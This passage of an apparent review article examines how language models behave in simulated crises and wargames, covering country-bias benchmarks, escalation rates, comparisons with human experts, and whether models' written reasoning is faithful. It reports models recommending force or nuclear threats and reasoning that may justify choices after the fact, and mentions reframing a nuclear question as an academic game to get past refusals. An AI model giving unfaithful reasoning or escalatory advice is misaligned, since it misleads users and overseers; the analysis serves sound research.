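Moving the stories from the real world to an imaginary one made almost no difference on average. GPT-4o cooperated 59 per cent of the time in both. Some particular cases changed a lot, however. In fifth-century politics between allies, GPT-4o cooperated in 98 per cent of real-world stories and 37 per cent of imaginary ones, and the other two models showed similar drops. The real-world stories had to feature confirmed historical figures who could plausibly have dealt with each other, so the change also replaced known people with invented ones. Disguising real countries in a simulation, as Rivera and colleagues did with colour names, may still affect particular cases even if it has little effect on average.

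The models often wrote in their reasoning that a story was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their choices varied as widely in those cases as in the others, so recognising the game evidently did not lead them to repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect.

Some of the variation is noise. Robinson and Burden showed each story twice, with the A and B options swapped. The swap alone changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Llama and Claude and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. The models usually cooperated a little less when cooperation came second. Even so, a simple statistical model using only the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options predicted 70 to 74 per cent of the choices, compared with about 52 to 59 per cent for always guessing a language model's more common answer.

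### Advice to named countries

Real country names add far more than a setting to a scenario. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", with 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They then filled in country names to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

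In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and believes it can at least match Actor B's forces in the disputed area. The model must advise Actor A either to accept the treaty or to rush troops into the area and negotiate from there.

When the escalation questions offered two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama 3.1 model advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* (2025), a summary of the results for policymakers, also lists France among the countries that received more escalatory advice than Russia or China. According to CSIS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time across all countries, compared with about 45 per cent for the smaller Llama model.

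Changing a country's name in these scenarios often changed its opponent too. In the border scenario, the United States faced Mexico, Russia faced China and India faced Pakistan. Sending troops against Mexico would be aggressive but would carry little risk of nuclear war, whereas a Russian move against China could start a war between two nuclear powers. A model could therefore recommend force more often for the United States because of the opponent it faced, without any bias towards Americans.

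Jensen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with only the scenarios that all five main countries shared, and the results were largely the same. This rules out the possibility that the United States merely received more warlike scenarios, but it does not remove the difference in opponents, since two countries can face different rivals in the same scenario.

#### Why the advice differs

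CSIS attributes the country differences to the models' training data. Jensen and colleagues suggest looking at regime type, because a long line of research links democracy to how states fight and cooperate. Neither explanation has been tested yet. The models chose force less often for Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas one might expect the opposite if they had simply copied the news.

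The question's wording may explain part of this. Jensen and colleagues asked how a country *should* respond, which can differ from how it will respond. Fine-tuning may have made the models less likely to encourage force by a state whose wars they have learned to condemn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals offer slight support for this idea. Its refusal rate for Russia was the highest for any country in the two-option escalation questions, but at just over 4 per cent it is far too low to account for the gap.

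The advice on other topics points to a different explanation. Every model recommended the cooperative option to each of the five countries more than 75 per cent of the time, and generally recommended it more often to the United States and the United Kingdom than to Russia, China or India. The models also usually recommended intervention abroad more often to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia. The two Western countries therefore received more advice to join agreements, send aid or troops, and use force. This looks more like an expectation that these countries take an active part in world affairs, while China and Russia hold back, than a bias towards war.

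CSIS suggests that the models favour cooperation because historical texts so often discuss Western-led institutions, which is plausible but untested. Whatever its source, the preference is evidence against the idea that any question about states prompts a realist answer, since arguments for joining and enforcing agreements are more typical of realism's liberal critics.

#### Balancing against the alternatives

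The alliance questions test realist behaviour most directly. All seven models chose balancing more often than any other strategy for all five countries, which looks like strong evidence for realism or for a large amount of realist theory in the training corpus.

Most of that lead comes from the design, as Jensen and colleagues partly acknowledge. Every alliance question offered a choice between balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning in 36 questions, power maximisation in 33 and buck-passing in 31. A model with no preference, choosing at random, would therefore pick balancing 50 per cent of the time, bandwagoning 18 per cent, power maximisation 16.5 per cent and buck-passing 15.5 per cent.

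The models tended to recommend power maximisation least often, which does not fit the view that they absorbed Mearsheimer's offensive realism. Qwen2 was an exception when it advised China, the United States and India. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than other models when it advised China, the United Kingdom and Russia. For three of the seven models, bandwagoning was the second most common advice to Russia.

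The wording of the options may also have helped the models to recognise the theory. In a sample question about a rising power, one answer begins "Balance against the rise of" and the other begins "Bandwagon with", which are the textbook names of the two strategies. A model trained on the literature could treat the question as an exam in international relations and choose balancing because it is the standard response to a rising power.

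#### What counts as bias towards a country

In studies of bias about race or gender, researchers usually expect a fair model to give the same answer whichever group the prompt names. Choi, Choi and colleagues, in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, argue that this standard does not apply to states, because states behave differently from one another. They define nation-level bias as a gap between how a country behaves and how a model portrays it.

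Their test used the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution. Four models voted as each permanent member's representative on 66 draft resolutions that failed between 2013 and 2024, and the researchers compared the answers with the real votes. They left out resolutions that passed, since no permanent member can have voted against those. If a model voted against drafts, or abstained, more often than the country had, they counted this as an unfavourable bias.

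The models were also asked directly which of two members was more irresponsible. Across the tests, they generally favoured the United Kingdom, France and the United States and disfavoured Russia, with mixed results for China. But most were negative about the United States when asked directly and positive about it in the voting. A model's stated opinion of a country is therefore a poor guide to how it will play that country. Models with stronger reasoning showed less bias and predicted the votes better.

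On this definition, the CSIS results do not yet amount to bias. They show that models give different advice to different countries, but there is no record of correct advice to compare it with. The voting test has a record to compare against, but it measures whether a model can imitate a country's known policy. A model could score perfectly by having learned the voting history, and the score would then not predict its decisions in a new crisis.

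### Threats, origins and languages in the Greenland game

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, changed how a dispute was described while keeping the same countries. They based their game on the United States' real campaign to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Six models at a time played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. In each round, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance.

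Eight models took part, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the baseline version, escalation made up 10.7 per cent of choices in the English-language games. When the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, the rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Every model also scored higher on an index that combined escalation, broken commitments and violations of norms. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.015) and largest for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (0.183).

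Adl and Williams take this as evidence that framing alone can make models more coercive. But the rates cover all six players, and a Danish government that learns its ally may seize its territory has good reason to move troops or threaten sanctions. Some of the extra escalation may be resistance. The prompt added a threat, so a model uninfluenced by realist texts might also have escalated in self-defence.

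Another version stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. Escalation was 10.9 per cent, and Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercive framing. Their design does not support this, because the legal and coercive prompts were separate conditions. The fair comparison is with the baseline, where escalation was almost the same, at 10.7 per cent.

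A fourth, mixed condition could show whether legal language restrains a model that is also reading about a takeover. Its escalation rate can be estimated from the other published figures. Russia was a spoiler in half the design, and escalation averaged 16.1 per cent with the spoiler and 22.2 per cent without it. If the games were spread about evenly across the conditions and the two versions of Russia, the overall average was about 19 per cent, and the mixed condition would have been near 26 per cent. That is close to the rate for the coercion prompt alone, which suggests that the legal argument did little once the threat was present.

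Adl and Williams expected a disruptive Russia, the spoiler, to make everyone more aggressive, but the opposite happened. They suggest that an obvious troublemaker encouraged the other players to show restraint and appeal to institutions. That response would be unexpected from a model following the realist script, in which states respond to a hostile power by arming.

#### Chinese and Western models

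In the comparison by origin, three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) escalated more on average than four American models and the French model Mistral Large 3. The difference was highly significant in a test that treated each of 77,137 choices as a separate observation.

For a claim about national origin, though, the relevant sample is eight models. In the published ranking by escalation, the Chinese models came first, second and fifth, and xAI's Grok 4.2 almost tied with GLM-5.1. There are 56 ways to pick three models out of eight, and four of them give a set of ranks at least this high. If origin made no difference, a ranking this high or higher would occur about one time in 14. Companies also differ in their fine-tuning methods, so even a firm difference between the groups would not show that Chinese-language texts or Chinese political attitudes had caused it.

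#### Prompts in Danish and Chinese

Adl and Williams also planned to compare prompts in English, Danish and Chinese, but the data cannot support the comparison. They checked how long each answer took and how much text it contained, and found signs that a mock program had stood in for the models in many of the games. Mock answers typically took about two milliseconds, compared with about 24 seconds for real ones. None of the 1,043 games in Danish or Chinese qualified as real, so Adl and Williams call their language results exploratory.

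The finding that the United States sometimes gained concessions without any coercion depends heavily on those games, since 49 of the 58 games in which this happened were in Danish or Chinese. The "playbook" that DeepSeek followed in 32 games, alternating offers to Denmark with appeals to values, may therefore be largely a product of the mock program.

The English results are more reliable but still have problems. Of the 2,572 games in the main sample, 317 have the mock signature and 70 are uncertain. The simulator also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a call to a model failed, which probably lowered the escalation rates. If the mock games were spread evenly across conditions, they could account for at most 12 points of the 18-point rise under the coercion prompt, and only if none of them escalated at baseline and all of them did under that prompt. The rise is therefore probably real,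 though its size is uncertain.

The better evidence on language is still Touchent's experiment, in which some models launched far fewer nuclear strikes in Japanese, and Mehmetcik's smaller and more mixed results in Turkish. Jensen and colleagues tested their seven models only in English. Work by Waight and others on state media shows that texts can shift the views a model expresses, and the prompt experiments show that its choices can change with the language of the question. Linking these findings would require showing that the texts available in a language cause the change in behaviour.

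A prompt's language also suggests who is asking. A question in Danish about Greenland probably comes from a Dane, and a model that adapts its advice to its likely reader might answer differently for that reason, even if it had learned the same view of the crisis from its Danish and English texts.

### What a label effect proves

In the cover-story experiments, several models chose differently when only the description changed, so their choices did not depend on the stated payoffs alone, and a simulation's results depend on its wording. This does not prove that the models were repeating text from their training data, because a label also carries information about the situation.

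In Jervis's Stag Hunt, changing who the other side is can change the correct move even when the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the payoffs make holding back the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. A player told that the other side is a long-standing ally might reasonably put that probability at 60 per cent, and should hold back. A player told that it is an old enemy might reasonably say 40 per cent, and should attack. People would do the same, so a model that responds this way is not necessarily repeating realist theory from its training data.

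The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test because expectations about the other player do not affect the best choice. If the prompt gives the payoffs as numbers and states the same goal in every version, a label can change a model's choice only by bringing in aims or associations from outside the game. Neither cover-story experiment met both conditions. Lorè and Heydari gave the numbers but changed the goals, and Robinson and Burden left the models to infer the payoffs from the stories.

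If realist texts make models warlike whenever they play states, models should cooperate less as states than as firms or friends in the same game. In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, two of the three models were more cooperative as delegates than as executives. In Robinson and Burden's stories, present-day global politics was among the most cooperative topics. Both results go against the prediction, but neither experiment put the players in a military crisis, where realist writing is most relevant.

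Neutral names would not rule out the confound either. Chupilkin's games show that a model can attack without being told it is a state, but the word "attack" in the prompt may be enough to make it treat an anonymous agent as an enemy.

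## Comparisons with human players and the reasons models give

If people escalate in a simulated crisis as readily as language models do, the crisis may be causing the escalation in both. Researchers have checked this by giving people and models the same exercise. They have also collected the models' written explanations for their moves, which might reveal why the models made them.

### Experts and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

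*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The experts came from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, government and universities, and played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's first priority was to protect American service members, followed by limiting damage to the ships and then avoiding escalation.

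The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended when the ships should open fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of a team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the militia. In the second move, teams recommended a response to a China that either wanted to escalate or preferred the status quo. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total.

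The models played separately from the experts. In each of 80 games, a model wrote a discussion among the six members of a team and then gave the team's decisions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for ten and nine. "About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a loose standard with so few games. If half the expert teams chose an action, a model could have chosen it in anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of its games and still counted as a match.

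On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose an order to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to choose automated targeting with the AI weapon, so they were more willing than the experts to escalate through a new weapon, though less willing to shoot first. On the second move, all three models favoured a surge in domestic weapons production, but their other preferences differed. For example, GPT-3.5 favoured calling up reserves, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

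GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The two higher priorities were to protect the crews and the ships, and GPT-3.5 may have taken these as reasons to shoot.

Lamparth and colleagues also described every player on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", but neither description significantly changed any model's choices. This suggests that not every role cue steers a model, though the study never varied the players' role as advisers to the president in a military crisis. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to have a real discussion, so a model could reach the experts' decision without the argument that had led the experts to it.

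Simulated teams that began with de-escalatory actions turned aggressive more often than expert teams that began the same way. In the second move, 65 per cent of these expert teams (plus or minus about 14 points) chose aggressive actions, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. Human and simulated teams that began aggressively nearly always continued that way.

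Computer models can play wargames more aggressively than people even when they have not been trained on text. Lamparth and colleagues cite Emery's history of wargaming at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to which play became more "rational" and nuclear use more common when the US military replaced human players with computer models. The people who designed those models had presumably read strategic theory, however.

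### Newer models and graduate students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* used more recent models but less experienced human players. Each group of graduate students in the United States played one actor in one of four exercises, about the Middle East, the Arctic, an American wildfire, and a dispute between the United States, China and Taiwan. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models received the same briefings and menus. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model picked the same action as the students.

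| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The top four models did clearly better than that in the first round, but no model did in the second. The study also has about one student choice for each decision, so it cannot show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

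Agreement between the models and the students fell between rounds partly because the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round. That exercise seems to account for 18 of the 63 decisions in the first round and none of the 45 in the second. If ChatGPT matched the students on 14 of those 18, its agreement in the other three exercises did not fall. Gemini's agreement in those three must have fallen at least slightly, even if it matched the students on all 18 wildfire decisions.

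The students also heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the prompt asked each model for both rounds in a single answer. Each student group decided for one actor, while each model decided for every government in the crisis. A player who controls both sides of a dispute has less to fear from the other side, which may be one reason the models wrote so much about cooperation.

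All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices became more severe too. The models had not seen any events, so they cannot have been responding to them. The second set of menus may have offered harsher options, or the models may have learned from accounts of crises that crises worsen before they ease. Comparing the severity of the two sets of menus would help to distinguish these explanations.

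### Nuclear advice without human answers

The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has no human baseline. Jensen and colleagues did not include one because experts can disagree sharply on these questions, so they would have needed answers from a wide range of experts. They recommend that future researchers collect such answers.

Without human players for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model recommends nuclear threats too often. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers to the escalation questions when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, although the rest of the scenario stayed the same. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a human expert told to advise it might also recommend threats more often.

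The models' answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Comparing models with people therefore requires repeated runs, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* appears to base its comparison on a single set of choices per model.

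In the other parts of the benchmark, a model's behaviour in one area did little to predict its behaviour in another. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time. Yet when asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, the models advised against it in about 99 per cent of answers. The states in those scenarios had all at some time had the motive or the means to build a bomb, and included Ukraine, South Korea and Iran.

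That near-unanimity is hard to reconcile with the claim that models repeat realist theory. Realists expect a threatened state to provide for its own security, and Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. A model heavily influenced by that literature should sometimes have recommended acquiring nuclear weapons. Either the much larger body of writing against proliferation outweighed the realist literature, or fine-tuning taught the models not to give that advice.

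### People who have read the same theory

A close match between models and experts would not remove the confound, because officers and analysts also study deterrence theory as part of their training. A shared choice could therefore come from the incentives or from the theory. Comparisons with historical records have the same weakness. Adl and Williams mapped their eight actions onto the International Crisis Behavior dataset to compare the models with states in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. The leaders of those states had advisers who knew strategic theory, and the models' training data probably includes accounts of the disputes.

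How much this matters depends on whether learning a theory changes what people do. Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, argued that ideas about world politics can be self-fulfilling. The examples were the democratic peace, the theory that democracies seldom fight each other, and the commercial peace, the theory that trading partners seldom do. Houghton did not examine realism, but Yu, in a commentary for the Hudson Institute, makes a similar argument about the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. Yu warns that leaders who become convinced war is unavoidable start to behave as though it is. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Houghton nor Yu measures the effect.

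#### Realist wording in a two-state game

Komasová (2016), in *Vliv diskurzu mezinárodních vztahů na rozhodování v experimentální interakci*, tested whether the vocabulary of international relations theory affects people's decisions. In this Czech experiment, 282 people, mostly students and graduates, led the fictional state of Arálie and decided whether to cooperate with a neighbour, Berílie, on matters such as a joint dam, tariffs and a disputed border. Everyone faced the same decisions and the same fixed replies from a computer, but each person was randomly assigned a version of the story written in realist, neoliberal (which stresses trade and institutions) or constructivist vocabulary.

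Over the six scored decisions, people who read the realist version cooperated 3.5 times on average, compared with 4.0 for the neoliberal version and 3.9 for the constructivist one. Only the gap between the realist and neoliberal groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). The gap was widest on the first decision, about scientific cooperation, when 33 per cent of the realist group cooperated compared with 54 per cent of the neoliberal group. It disappeared on two decisions straight after Berílie had refused to cooperate, so direct evidence about the neighbour seems to have influenced people more than the vocabulary did.

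Realist wording made these participants less cooperative even though only 7 per cent of them had studied politics, security or international relations, so the effect did not require a realist education. A model that becomes less cooperative when its briefing uses realist terms is therefore behaving as some people do.

#### Economics students and the self-interested player

Economists have studied for longer how learning a theory affects behaviour, because economics students learn a model in which everyone pursues their own gain. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas for real money. Economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. When players could make each other unenforceable promises to cooperate, the gap nearly disappeared (28.6 against 25.9 per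 cent).

Even if economics students expect worse of other people, that cannot be the whole explanation for their defecting more often. When Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate, 58 per cent of the economics students said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

It is harder to tell whether the course changed the students or attracted selfish ones. Students outside economics defected less as they approached graduation, while economics students hardly changed. Frank and colleagues thought this suggested the training had some effect, but admitted that their evidence on the cause was weaker than their evidence of a difference. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, replied that play in games may not reflect real conduct. In their experiment, people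 who came across a lost envelope of money in an economics class were more likely to post it to its owner.

Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) solved the selection problem in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* by assigning lessons at random. Their 276 students played several games, read a short text and played the games again. One text explained how economists think a self-interested player should choose, another described how people actually play, and a control text covered only how to design games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection rose from 59 to 82 per cent after the first text and from 63 to 74 per cent after the control text, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

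The first text had a stronger effect in a game about dividing 20 dollars, in which the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Average offers fell from $8.76 to $4.70, while those in the control group fell from $8.37 to $7.76. Students also gave away less in a game the text had not discussed, so they were not only copying its worked examples. The text about how people actually play had almost no effect. Writing that tells states how to survive may therefore influence readers more than writing that records what states have done, although some students may simply have followed what looked like instructions.

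A lasting effect is harder to find. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, studied four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared changes between groups of students, to separate the effect of a course from the kind of student who takes it. They found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest. A theory may change choices mostly while it is fresh in the mind, which would reconcile the two results. The students had also probably met the basic model before, so another course may have added little.

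For people, there is stronger evidence that theory affects a decision when presented just beforehand than that years of studying it change behaviour. Language models may differ, since training alters the model itself while a prompt does not. But the human results make it risky to treat expert players as a neutral standard, because they read the same realist ideas in the briefing as the model does.

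### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A model that writes about deterrence before threatening a rival may have worked out that a threat serves its aims, may be writing what advisers usually write in policy documents, or may have already settled on the threat and be supplying a respectable justification. The transcripts that Rivera and colleagues, Payne, and Chupilkin collected would look much the same in each case.

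People's explanations raise a similar difficulty. In the experiment by Frank and colleagues, 31 per cent of economics students explained their choices only by features of the game, compared with 17 per cent of other students, who more often mentioned their partners or human nature. Economics training may have affected both the students' choices and how they described them.

#### Labelling the arguments

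*LLMs as Strategic Actors* reports a cooperative tone in models' explanations, based on GPT-4o's labels for the main argument of each one. The most common label, "Strategic Stability & De-escalation", covered 34 to 38 per cent of explanations. GPT-4o's instructions defined that label to include avoiding escalation, but also deterrence, the balance of power and the security dilemma, so a call for calm and a call for a show of strength could both receive it.

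The study's own table places this label on the strategic side, along with economic interest, which covered another 17 to 21 per cent of the main arguments. By this grouping, at least half of the main arguments were strategic, and multilateral cooperation accounted for only 12 to 16 per cent. The models may well have preferred calm, but the labels cannot show that they avoided realist arguments.

The answer format is a further problem because the prompt required the title of the chosen action before the explanation. A language model writes in order, so unless it reasoned privately beforehand, the explanation could not have influenced the choice. Jensen and colleagues asked for a short rationale before the answer, so the rationale could at least have influenced it.

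#### Testing whether reasoning drives the answer

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before answering, and researchers call it faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that in legal work a model could write plausible reasoning that masks biases learned from its training data. A model's strategic reasoning could mask a learned habit of escalation in the same way.

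*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause. A crisis prompt contains many such cues, such as a warning about decline or a list that puts military moves first, and a model's explanation of its move may leave out the cue that influenced it.

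*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt affects the answer directly, the reasoning may be a justification after the fact. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on the reasoning.

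Two crisis studies come close to this test. Lamparth and colleagues varied the length of the discussion a model wrote before deciding. Longer discussions made the decisions more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. They saw no sign that the models had decided first and written the discussion to fit. But they scored aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, and models also chose more actions in total after longer discussions, which could raise the score by itself.

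In Touchent's nuclear game, changing only the language of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning changed how often it launched, so the written reasoning seems to have influenced its decision. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game to get all nine to answer. The reasons they gave in that setting may not carry over to advice about a real war.

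Some decisions probably depend on written reasoning more than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues which suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Working back from the last round of a ten-round game takes several steps, so a model may need to write them down. Choosing between "attack" and "do nothing" takes hardly any, so a page about credibility may not affect the choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes more evidence that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than the text it shows to users.

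Even perfectly faithful reasoning would not show why a model favors a particular argument. Suppose a model writes that backing down would invite further attacks, and this argument does cause it to escalate. The model may have chosen the argument because it fits the payoffs or because it is common in books about crises. The written reasoning would look the same in both cases, so only changing the situation could distinguish them.

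*Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test of the reasons models give. The experimenter finds the factor a model called decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the choice changes as the reasoning implied. The test would suit GPT-5.2's last-turn strike in Payne's tournament, because the games with and without deadlines differed in too many ways to isolate the reason the model gave.

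## Historical recall and changes to training

Besides the border dispute between Red and Blue, League and Dawson ran a set of wargames about the Napoleonic Wars. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of them, whatever the state of the game, which looks like recitation of the historical record. Napoleon lost most of his army in the real invasion, and the defeat led to his fall. A model using this history to pursue France's interests would have had good reason not to invade, and a model applying realist theory would have invaded only when the balance of power favoured it.

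League and Dawson describe these games in a single sentence and don't say which model they used, how many games it played or how far the games departed from history. If France was always strong and always on bad terms with Russia, invading may have been a reasonable choice each time. League and Dawson propose a study that starts from the exact historical record and moves away from it in steps, to find when a model stops following history. They expect models to recite less when they have detailed information about the state of the game.

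### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

This way of testing for recitation comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment by researchers at MIT and Boston University that League and Dawson cite. The experiment took 11 tasks that language models could already do and changed the conditions of each, but kept the method of solving it the same. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Someone who understands addition can do the base-9 sum by carrying at nine instead of ten, which someone who has only memorised base-10 sums cannot do.

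| Task | Usual condition | Changed condition | Check that the model understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 10 | base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | give the next number after a given one |
| Programming | Python counts list items from 0 | an invented language counts them from 1 | do simple look-ups in a list |
| Logic | premises agree with common sense | premises contradict common sense | pick the premise that holds in the prompt |
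| Chess openings | standard starting positions | knights and bishops swap places | say where those pieces start |

The last column matters because a model could fail the changed task by overlooking the new condition. A model that passes the check but still gives the old answer has recognized the change without applying it to the task.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability and also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. Recitation is therefore a matter of degree, and a model can recite in one part of a task and reason in another. The drop in performance measures recitation only if the changed task is no harder in itself, which is difficult to guarantee. The developers have since replaced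 all four models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

In a crisis game, a researcher could run the same kind of check by asking a nation agent, before it moves, which side is stronger. League and Dawson do not report such a check, so their French players may have misread the situation rather than ignored it. Unlike arithmetic problems, crises also lack definitive correct answers, so an invasion that a historian would call a mistake could still be a defensible gamble.

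Later work has tried to train models out of reciting history. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, argued that factual questions show only part of how well a model reasons. They devised scores that combine accuracy on factual and "what if" questions, and fine-tuned models to improve those scores. If such training works, a model's tendency to recite history would depend partly on how its developer tuned it, and one company's model might abandon Napoleon's plans more readily than another's.

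### Refighting the First World War

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, simulated the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. They expected that a model given real names might reproduce what happened, so they disguised the countries. In the First World War version, Britain became Country B, France Country F and the German Empire Country G, though the United States kept its name. Alsace-Lorraine, which France had lost to Germany in 1871, became "two iron mines", and the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand became that of the king of Country A.

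Each of the eight countries had a profile that described its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policy and public mood. One model, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, played all of them. In each round a country could mobilise, declare war, propose alliances or treaties, send messages or wait. The prompts had each country identify its potential allies and enemies before choosing an action, which built some balance-of-power thinking into the procedure. A world war broke out in every standard run.

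To test whether the models were recalling history, Hua and colleagues reran the First World War simulation with the real names and told the models to replicate history. The table shows each version's average agreement with the historical record over seven runs, in per cent.

| Model | Alliances, disguised | Alliances, named | Wars declared, disguised | Wars declared, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
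| GPT-4 | 78 | 97 | 55 | 14 |
| Claude 2 | 61 | 97 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 97 | 8 | 13 |

The score for wars is the number of wars that appear in both the simulation and the historical record, divided by the number that appear in either. The named runs scored badly because the models declared almost all the wars of 1914 to 1918 at once, while the researchers' record stopped in early August 1914. In the named runs, all three models gave the same nearly perfect answer on alliances, and the countries never signed non-intervention treaties, which were common in the disguised runs. Because the disguised runs varied much more, Hua and colleagues concluded that the disguise had prevented the models from simply remembering the history.

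The comparison with the named runs is limited because those runs changed the instructions as well as the names. They show that the models could reproduce the events of 1914 when told to, but not what the models would have done with real names and the ordinary instructions. Hua and colleagues also never asked the models in the disguised runs which war they thought they were in, so readers can only infer whether the models recognised it.

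Some details count against the models simply replaying history. GPT-4's Britain declared war on Germany in only one of seven runs, although that declaration is among the best-known facts about 1914. Historically, Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium, which was not in the simulation. In another run, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia. GPT-4 seems to have worked largely from the country profiles, which would often have led it to the historical alliances anyway because they described the countries' real grievances. GPT-3.5 did not recognisably replay history, and had Britain at war with France and the United States at war with Serbia.

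#### Altered triggers and altered countries

Hua and colleagues then changed the starting conditions, mostly with GPT-4 and about three runs for each change.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| No provocation ("Today is sunny, and nothing special happened") | no war, but the usual two alliances formed and all eight countries mobilised |
| Germany sinks a British ship | war in one of three runs |
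| Austria-Hungary and Russia clash over a strait | world war in two of three runs |
| Prompts encourage aggressive action | declarations of war in the first round |
| Prompts advise caution | no war in ten rounds |
| France's forces tripled, or Germany's cut to a third | no clear change in when or whether they fought |
| No past grievances between France and Germany | the two did not fight each other |
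| American public becomes patriotic and confident | the United States seeks alliances with Britain and France at once |

If GPT-4 had been replaying 1914, it should have gone to war whatever the trigger, but it did not. Cautious aims in the prompt were enough to keep the peace for ten rounds, so the stated aims mattered a good deal.

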